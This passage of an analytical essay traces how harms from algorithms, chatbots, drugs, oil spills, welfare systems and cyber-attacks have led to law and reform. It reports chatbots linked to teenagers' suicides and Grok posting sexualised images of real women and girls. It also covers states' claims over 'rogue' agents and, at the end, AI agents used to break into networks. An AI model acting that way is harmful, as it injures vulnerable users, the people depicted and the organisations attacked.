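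Students demonstrated in Westminster, some chanting obscenities about "the algorithm". On 17 August, Williamson and Ofqual gave way and let students have the grade their teachers had estimated if it was higher than the algorithm's. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned later that month.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

Bereaved parents had a harder task because they had to show that a product had contributed to a suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Raine's father and Garcia testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025.

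California acted before Congress did. Garcia had already appeared with state senator Steve Padilla to call for his bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and had testified at several hearings. The final votes were 33 to 3 in the state senate and 59 to 1 in the assembly, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

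The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to have a procedure for preventing chatbots from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's suicide prevention office. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend entirely on officials.

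Garcia welcomed the law, but some of the bill's earlier supporters did not. After legislators changed the bill, a technology trade association came to support it and child-safety groups turned against it (CalMatters, 2025). James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. His group preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, and TechNet, an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

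The lawsuits may have achieved more than SB 243. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step the bill did not require. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Dewey expected new publics to struggle because they had to work through old institutions, but these families made considerable progress using ordinary liability law.

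### Sexual images made without consent

In October 2023, a boy at a Texas school used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, intervened. Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that October that boys at her New Jersey school had done something similar. Both girls campaigned for a law.

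Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Established victims' groups and Melania Trump supported the campaign. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Digital-rights groups objected that people could use the removal rule to censor lawful material.

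The Take It Down Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, but a much larger scandal broke before that deadline. Around New Year, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The Act covered publishing and removing such pictures, but did not ban the tools that make them.

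Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature. The US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make such images. Britain brought into force a law, passed the year before, that made creating them an offence.

In both American cases, the law came about 19 months after the first well-known harm. But campaigners can meet the same four conditions, which make organised pressure more likely, and still wait much longer. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths can point to named victims, rich and well-known companies to sue, experienced organisations and a specific bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed that bill in 2024, but it did not become law. *Social media companies sued over deaths of four teens* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes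 federal legislation as moving at a glacial pace after years of lobbying by parents.

### "Networked trouble"

Some AI failures become public controversies because people online find a way to demonstrate them. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software, which automatically cropped pictures to fit, kept McConnell's face and cut Obama's both times. Thousands of people saw the post, and many tried their own versions, including one with characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter eventually stopped using the software.

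Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that the software's failure had no political force until people gave it some. He suggests that to do this, people need posts and news stories that carry the example to a large audience, a simple format that anyone can copy, and a record that still looks damning out of context. He reserves the term "AI incident" for failures that have gained this political force. His definition therefore excludes serious failures that nobody acts on, which most official definitions would include.

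His paper is a short commentary on one case, and he offers these ideas as hypotheses. Twitter could also remove the software easily. Persuasive demonstrations can be unrepresentative, too. Twitter's systematic tests found a real bias of about 4 per cent in favour of white faces over black ones, but this was far smaller than the viral pictures implied.

The idea fits the other cases reasonably well. Students could compare their two grades, Grok's pictures appeared in public, and the bereaved families had chat logs they could quote in court. It also suggests that the public may struggle to get evidence about AI agents. If an agent misbehaves inside a company's test environment, outsiders cannot repeat the test and the company holds the logs, so the public may depend on the company, a whistleblower or another victim for evidence.

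### Narrow rules and lasting organisations

Campaigns of this kind tend to win rules about one product. SB 243 excludes customer-service bots, most voice-controlled speakers and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The English students got their grades back, and in 2021 the government relied on teachers' grades without an algorithm. But people gained no new right to challenge automated decisions elsewhere. A narrow law can make a broader one harder to pass, since legislators can say they have dealt with the problem.

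Defenders of these campaigns reply that the organisations outlast the first law. Williams and Payne's review offers some support for this, finding that groups with broad aims tend to grow and shrink quickly, while those with specific aims grow more slowly but are less likely to collapse. Williams and Payne add that a group's size probably matters little when it relies mainly on lawsuits. *To Fukushima with love* studied 31 people who had remained active over Three Mile Island for more than three decades. Three Mile Island Alert now opposes a plan to reopen Unit 1, which closed in 2019, to supply electricity to Microsoft. But the group lost its first fight over that reactor, so its survival doesn't show that it has influence.

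AI campaigners have built on earlier work more quickly. A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its supporters filed much of the same text as a proposed ballot measure, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, had already brought a dozen cases against OpenAI with other lawyers when it filed four more in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' complaints were mainly about harm to users, especially children, but also raised the danger of "rogue" agents committing computer crimes. Iowa included a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

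Those complaints are the best evidence so far that a campaign about one AI product can help people challenge another. The families were only partly responsible for them, however. State attorneys general have permanent staff and their own legal powers, and many of their arguments came from earlier cases against Meta over social media.

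## How public pressure becomes law

Legislators can answer public pressure with hearings and promises, but to change the law they need a bill that enough of them will vote for. Congress passed the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after well-known disasters, but each time it had already been debating a bill for years. Comparing the bills from before and after each disaster shows what the disaster changed.

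### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Patients had until then taken the drug safely as tablets or powder, but the company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

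Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, who helped draft the bill, named four main groups that had weakened or delayed it.

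- Makers of proprietary medicines (branded remedies advertised to the public) wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once.
- The Federal Trade Commission, a rival agency, wanted to keep control of advertising and lobbied Congress to do so.
- Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule official limits on lead and arsenic left on fruit.
- Publishers feared losing advertising revenue.

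Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass, and the fight was over how strong it would be. The deaths led to a new requirement that companies satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. No earlier version of the bill had included this, and Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if one of them had become law. The drafters had avoided licensing in 1933, and he believed a broad licensing system could never have passed. Yet in May 1938 the Senate approved a safety check on new drugs without debate.

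Political scientists often assume that a tragedy causes an outcry, which causes regulation. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, examines this "tragedy narrative" using the 1938 act. Carpenter's later history of the FDA, reviewed in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, shows how much officials and organised groups shaped the political meaning of the deaths. Newspapers at first played down the poisonings as a problem among Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease, although the victims were far more varied. Coverage changed after the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, released photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died. FDA officials took reporters along on the hunt for the remaining bottles and used the occasion to call for licensing.

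The girl was Joan Nidiffer, and her mother had sent the picture to President Roosevelt with a letter describing Joan's death. Wallace included both in his official report to Congress, alongside proposals for changing the law (Gaw, 2015, *Drugs that will take little lives*).

Mass public pressure seems to have mattered less than is usually claimed. Cavers found that *The New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. The steady pressure came from officials and national women's organisations. Cavers admitted that he was a biased judge, but his point about the newspaper was based on its own index.

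The bill's opponents also got much of what they wanted. The Federal Trade Commission kept its authority over advertising, and the apple growers won a weakened form of the court review they had sought. The deaths overcame resistance to regulating new drugs, the subject they directly concerned, but did little to help the rest of the bill.

An earlier mass poisoning had not changed the law. In 1930, during Prohibition, thousands of Americans lost the use of their legs after drinking a contaminated ginger extract that was popular for its alcohol. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* describes how neighbours, and even the victims themselves, blamed the victims' irresponsibility. The victims' association claimed 30,000 members and sought federal compensation without success. The victims had little sympathy and no reform bill before Congress, and it is hard to say which hurt them more.

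### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The next major drug law began as an attack on high prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry, which produced figures such as a mark-up of 1,891 per cent on prednisone, a steroid. His bill would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of 8 per cent. It would also have required proof that drugs worked.

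*The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how opponents stopped Kefauver's drug bill. Drug companies presented the bill as an attack on free enterprise, a serious charge during the Cold War. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on income from drug advertising, insisted that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, and the Kennedy administration withdrew its support. In June 1962 his opponents in the Senate gutted the bill at a meeting he did not know about.

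By then, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries had recommended for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused since 1960 to approve it without better evidence of safety. One of Kefauver's aides passed her story to *The Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page on 15 July 1962. Morton Mintz, who wrote the article, recalled in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that Congress suddenly "became a tiger". It passed the amendments within three months.

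Kefauver had used the disaster to rescue his bill, but Congress dropped the provisions he had started with, on patents and prices, which the industry hated most. It kept the requirement that companies prove a drug's effectiveness through what the law called "adequate and well-controlled" studies. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* lists further changes. Companies had to report harmful effects promptly, most people in drug trials had to give informed consent, and the FDA had to actively approve a new drug, whereas applications had previously taken effect after 60 days unless the agency objected.

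The new law only partly addressed what had gone wrong. Congress required proof that drugs were effective because the bill already before it included that requirement. But nobody had complained that thalidomide didn't work as a sedative, and Kelsey had been able to keep it off the market under the old law. The new rules on drug trials were more relevant to the disaster. While waiting for approval, the manufacturer had given doctors about 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, which reached some 20,000 Americans, and the FDA later traced 17 cases of birth defects to the drug.

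### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

The Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to pass a single law on who should pay for spills. In 1986 it had created a trust fund to cover clean-up costs but had never authorised anyone to collect or spend the money.

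The House of Representatives and the Senate disagreed over whether a national limit on polluters' liability should override state law. Many coastal states set no limit, but oil and shipping companies wanted a single national one. The House repeatedly backed the companies' position, which would also have let the United States join new international agreements on compensation. Senators from coastal states refused to accept it. One of them, George Mitchell of Maine, became Senate majority leader two months before the spill.

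Afterwards, few members of Congress wanted to be seen limiting what an oil company owed. More accidents kept up the pressure, including tanker spills in Rhode Island, Texas and the Delaware River, all within about a day in June 1989. The final bill let states keep their own rules. It passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0, and President Bush signed it in August 1990.

The act made shipowners pay for clean-up and damage up to a limit that did not apply in cases of gross negligence. It also activated the trust fund with a tax of five cents a barrel, required companies to plan for large spills, and phased out single-hull tankers. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have cut the Alaskan spill by more than half.

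The act also required industry-funded councils of local Alaskans, including members from fishing, Native and environmental groups, to monitor the oil terminals and tankers in Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. The councils can inspect and advise but cannot give orders. Even so, few laws passed after disasters have given the people harmed as strong a permanent role in oversight.

Congress kept the United States out of the international compensation agreements by siding with the states. But the American rule on double hulls pushed other governments to adopt a similar worldwide standard in 1992.

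### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

When a government's own system causes the harm, the people who must write the remedy may first have to admit they were responsible. Officials can delay that admission because they hold the records.

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013 a television programme revealed that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax authority set up an anti-fraud team and used a self-learning algorithm to select applications for checking. Amnesty International and the Dutch data protection authority later established that the system had treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

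Parents faced extreme penalties for mistakes. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000 and the parent paid only €900 of her €1,000 share. Under the tax authority's reading of the law, she could have to repay all €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019. Families lost homes and jobs, and officials labelled parents fraudsters without telling them what they had done wrong.

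Some parents found a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who noticed that many clients of one childcare agency had the same problem. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years extracting documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Almost 70,000 people eventually applied for compensation, and officials recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

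Mark Rutte's government accepted responsibility for the scandal by resigning on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Rutte had led the government for most of the scandal, but his party came first in the election and he remained prime minister until 2024.

The practical reforms were more modest. Parliament changed the law in 2020 so that officials could reduce unreasonable repayment demands. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years while officials examined their files, and the total cost rose to billions of euros. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state. In 2023 the data protection authority also gained a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

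A public register of government algorithms opened in December 2022. Its entries explain what a system is for and how an agency uses it, so journalists and campaigners no longer have to find out by accident that it exists. When the register opened, no law required agencies to list their algorithms, and registration gave people no new right to challenge a decision. A parent accused of fraud in 2014 would have gained more from a court willing to consider whether the repayment was reasonable.

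### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's scheme used a simple calculation. From 2015 the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. It often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Someone might earn A$26,000 from January to June, lose her job, and correctly claim benefits from July to December. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The system then flags her as overpaid, and she has to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

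The government used averaging to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and collected roughly A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not appear lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against such debts in several cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and other people could not use the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them.

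Victoria Legal Aid eventually brought a case in the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it agreed to repay what it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, followed in 2022 after a change of government. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The evidence it uncovered helped the victims reopen their claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

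Several of the reforms gave people outside the department more power to check it. Parliament replaced the appeals tribunal in 2024 and revived an expert council to watch for recurring faults in government decisions. An amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to say in their privacy policies when computers use personal information to make important decisions. The government accepted the commission's 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, but rejected its closing proposal to end the blanket secrecy of cabinet documents. A public service commission inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but penalties were light because many had already left.

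Australia did more than the Netherlands to strengthen outside review, but less to disclose which algorithms the state uses. In both countries the victims received money years late, and the largest changes came through existing institutions (courts, parliament and the press). An election helped in Australia mainly because the new ministers had no reason to protect their predecessors.

### Do laws fit only the last disaster?

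Critics of such laws argue that legislators who write them in a hurry focus on the accident they have just seen. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, bans from Prince William Sound any tanker that has spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989, two days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing far more oil than the Exxon Valdez had. The act was much better suited to tanker spills. For a well of that kind, it limited the operator's liability to $75 million beyond the cost of clean-up, though BP, the operator, agreed to pay more.

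Reforms can also miss failings inside the regulator. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder (2023) discusses an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved on disputed evidence. He warns that too much attention to one notorious drug can hide institutional problems that began earlier and remain after the reform.

Others think the drug laws went too far. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so it could have passed routine animal tests. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that myths about the affair led the FDA to obstruct useful medicines for decades.

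Their best-known statistic appears in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Some of the lost drugs would have been ineffective, because the FDA's later review judged about a third of those approved between 1938 and 1962 to be so. If that share applies to the yearly average, approvals of effective drugs fell from about 31 a year to at most 16. The comparison is rough, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries anyway, but the loss of ineffective drugs leaves a large part of the fall unexplained.

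The Dutch crackdown is a clearer case of overreaction. Politicians responded to a real fraud by tightening enforcement against a whole population, which harmed thousands of innocent families. Public anger about fraud made the state less answerable, so we can predict little about whether a reform will make the state more answerable from the harm that provoked it.

The broadest comparison is *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener. Its ten case studies examine how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction, while others tightened standards, required more disclosure or reorganised their agencies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, but France kept its own running and ordered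 safety improvements. Because both were responding to the same accident, their earlier politics and institutions must explain much of the difference.

These findings are evidence against both the view that disasters usually cause overreaction and the view that they reliably cause reform. But the book is a weaker guide to what follows smaller incidents, because its editors chose major crises. The editors recommend that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Such a body already has trained staff when an accident happens, and it has less reason to defend the rules because it does not write them.

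Defenders of laws passed after disasters have a good example in Kelsey. Congress wrote the 1938 safety check after a poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol, killed people within weeks. More than twenty years later, Kelsey used it against thalidomide, which harmed children before birth. The law worked against a danger Congress had not foreseen because it required the FDA to examine the evidence for each new drug, rather than simply banning the solvent. California's chatbot law lists duties for one kind of product, which gives officials much less room to adapt.

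A regulator with that freedom still has reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved are easier to identify than patients who die waiting for a useful one. AIDS activists drew attention to those patients in October 1988, when more than a thousand people protested at the agency's headquarters. The FDA was already under pressure to speed up access to experimental treatments, and that same month it announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

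## What cyber-attacks have changed

After the drug poisonings and oil spills, people soon knew which company to blame. The victims of a cyber-attack may not notice it for months, and the attacker is often in another country and sometimes works for its government. Many AI harms are similar, so cyber-attacks are a closer precedent for them than most industrial accidents. But people harmed by an AI system that misbehaves by itself may be better placed than victims of cyber-attacks, because the system was usually built by a company that can be sued or regulated.

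### Five attacks, 2007–2021

| Attack | Damage | Time before a government publicly blamed someone | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April 2007 | Government, bank and news websites disrupted for about three weeks | Days (Russia), but without proof | NATO cyber policy and a research centre in Tallinn |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; some 19,000 cancelled appointments in England's health service | Five months (Britain) to seven months (United States); both blamed North Korea | Criminal charges, sanctions, money for hospital security |
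| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Nearly eight months (Russia's military) | Criminal charges, sanctions |
| SolarWinds, found December 2020 | Spies inside nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies | Three weeks ("likely" Russian); four months (Russia's foreign intelligence service) | Executive Order 14028 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast shut for five days | Three days (DarkSide, a criminal group) | Pipeline security directives; 2022 reporting law |

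The attacks on Estonia began after its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. The attackers used hijacked computers around the world to send websites more requests than they could handle. Estonia's foreign minister blamed the Kremlin, but that September the defence minister conceded that he had no proof that the Russian government was involved. Russia refused to help investigators. Estonia convicted one person, a student living in the country, and fined him about $1,600.

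NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in January 2008, and seven of its members founded a cyber defence centre in Tallinn that May. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004, so it had a plan ready when its allies became interested, which is consistent with Kingdon's account. The centre runs exercises and studies how international law applies to cyber-attacks, but it commands no forces and has no authority over governments.

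WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Both WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use, until somebody leaked the agency's hacking tool. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the health service could have prevented the attack with basic security.

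American senators introduced the PATCH Act to regulate when agencies must tell companies about security flaws, but Congress did not pass it. The White House published its own rules in November 2017, which a later president can change without a vote in Congress.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, from which it spread to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk. US prosecutors later charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and three North Korean intelligence officers over WannaCry, but had none of them in custody. The European Union created a system of sanctions for cyber-attacks in 2019 and first used it in 2020, against people and organisations linked to several attacks, including NotPetya and WannaCry.

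The SolarWinds attackers also hid their code in a software update, which up to 18,000 organisations installed. The security company FireEye discovered the code about nine months later, while investigating a theft of its own tools. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required federal agencies to encrypt data, use more than a password at login, and set security standards for the software they buy. Biden didn't need Congress because the order relied on the government's power to set conditions for its own suppliers, but this also meant the order had little direct effect on companies that don't sell to the government.

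The order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the body that investigates American air crashes. *Policy Shock* recommends permanent investigators of this kind. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it never reviewed SolarWinds, although the order had made that its first task. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies.

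Colonial Pipeline shut its pipeline as a precaution after ransomware infected its business network. The pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers queued for petrol in several states. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI recovered roughly half of it.

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines for years, but three weeks after the attack it ordered major operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In July it also required specific protections. The agency already had the legal power to issue these orders, which largely explains its speed. Operators complained that the July rules were too rigid, and a year later the agency gave them more freedom over how to meet its security goals.

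Congress took longer, passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the act to SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and fears of attacks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The act requires companies that provide essential services to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But these duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. Many commenters on the draft rule wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, more than four and a half years after the law passed.

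### Why officials led the response

These attacks met few of the conditions that helped the English students and the bereaved parents to organise. A patient who lost an appointment because of WannaCry had little chance of suing North Korea. The hospital was also a victim, and the patient probably had a new appointment before any government named the culprit. Few people affected by SolarWinds could have known they were, because the spies took information and left the computers working. The evidence against foreign governments came partly from intelligence agencies, which rarely publish their evidence in full. Most of the remedies, such as installing updates sooner, were too technical to draw people to a street protest.

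Cybersecurity therefore resembles Birkland's "policies without publics". Officials, security companies and large businesses deal with one another regularly, and they had proposals ready when an attack created an opportunity for reform. Most governments can't reach the attackers, so they regulate the organisations the attackers broke into, which each government can do only within its own borders.

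Victims of a cyber-attack can seek redress before the attackers are identified if a company they can sue is also to blame. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had failed to fix a known flaw. Customers and state attorneys general sued. In 2018 Congress gave everybody the right to freeze their credit file for free, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. The United States did not charge the suspected thieves, four members of China's military, until 2020.

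The pipeline directives show that a government can impose binding duties within weeks without a public campaign. But the duties mainly make companies answerable to officials. The 2022 law exempts companies' reports from freedom of information requests. Supporters of that secrecy argue that companies will report more candidly if rivals, hackers and lawyers can't read what they write. It also leaves citizens with less evidence to judge the companies or the officials.

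### Agreements at the United Nations

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under the norms, for example, a state should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let people use its territory for such attacks. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

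A new group of experts tried to go further, but its talks collapsed in June 2017 over how international law applied, a few days before NotPetya. Governments have since reaffirmed the norms. In 2024 they opened a directory of officials whom other states can contact in a cyber emergency, and in 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum for further talks. The directory is a modest reform, but it is useful if a government needs to find out quickly whether a neighbour's army or criminals attacked its hospitals. A binding limit on state attacks would be much harder to enforce because attackers can hide.

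The UN General Assembly adopted a binding treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Russia had long wanted an alternative to the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, and the Assembly had voted in 2019 to begin negotiations. More than 70 states signed the new convention at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

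States that join the treaty must outlaw offences such as hacking and online child abuse, and help one another to collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups and technology companies object mainly that this help covers any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the suspect used no computer to commit it. A government that imprisons people for insulting the king could ask another country for a critic's messages. The treaty's critics also fear that prosecutors will use the hacking offences against researchers who look for security flaws without permission.

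The convention's defenders point out that it forbids states to interpret it as allowing them to suppress human rights. A government can also refuse a request for cooperation if it believes the aim is to punish somebody for their political opinions. Critics reply that refusal is optional, so two repressive governments could still cooperate. Their objection seems strong, because the people most at risk would have to rely on governments that don't want to protect them.

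None of the five attacks explains why states agreed on the convention when they did. The convention could help police pursue a group like DarkSide, but only if the country where its members live cooperates, and it does not limit governments' own attacks. Governments that investigated WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds attributed all three to states. International reform has therefore gone furthest on crime, where governments can gain powers over other people without giving up any of their own.

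### What people want after an attack

Real attacks differ in so many ways that their effect on opinion is hard to isolate. A group of researchers, several at the University of Haifa in Israel, has used experiments instead. They show randomly chosen participants a made-up television report of an attack and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else.

For *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis reports of cyber-attacks on national infrastructure, which killed people in one version and nobody in another. Seeing the reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity policies. Participants who saw the lethal version were more inclined to want the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw the non-lethal version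 leaned towards closer state oversight of cybersecurity, although this could intrude on their privacy.

Other experiments tested support for retaliation. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Among the cyber-attacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained this better than fear did. In two related experiments with 2,585 people in the same countries, participants generally preferred cyber retaliation to conventional weapons, but this preference weakened once they had seen how destructive a cyber-attack could be.

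In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about hypothetical attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force to a cyber-attack than to the other kinds of attack.

People who see an attack may ask for regulation, surveillance or revenge, and a government can choose which of these demands to meet. None of the five attacks is known to have killed anyone, so the lethal scenarios go well beyond experience. Participants also answered soon after watching a report, while their anger was fresh, and their support for regulation in a survey doesn't show that they would campaign for it. The findings on retaliation may not carry over to an accident with an AI system, where there is no enemy to retaliate against.

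### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber-attacks within months. British officials had still not seen attackers exploit many more flaws when their annual review came out on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

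The attackers were using software that security specialists had built to test their clients' defences. It lets an AI agent search a network for weaknesses, try to break in and learn from each failure. People can run it cheaply on AI models that anyone can download, or on commercial models through resellers who provide illicit access. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The NCSC said that the agents were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It had good grounds for this advice, but the advice also makes the attacks look like a result of the victims' poor security rather than a reason to regulate AI.

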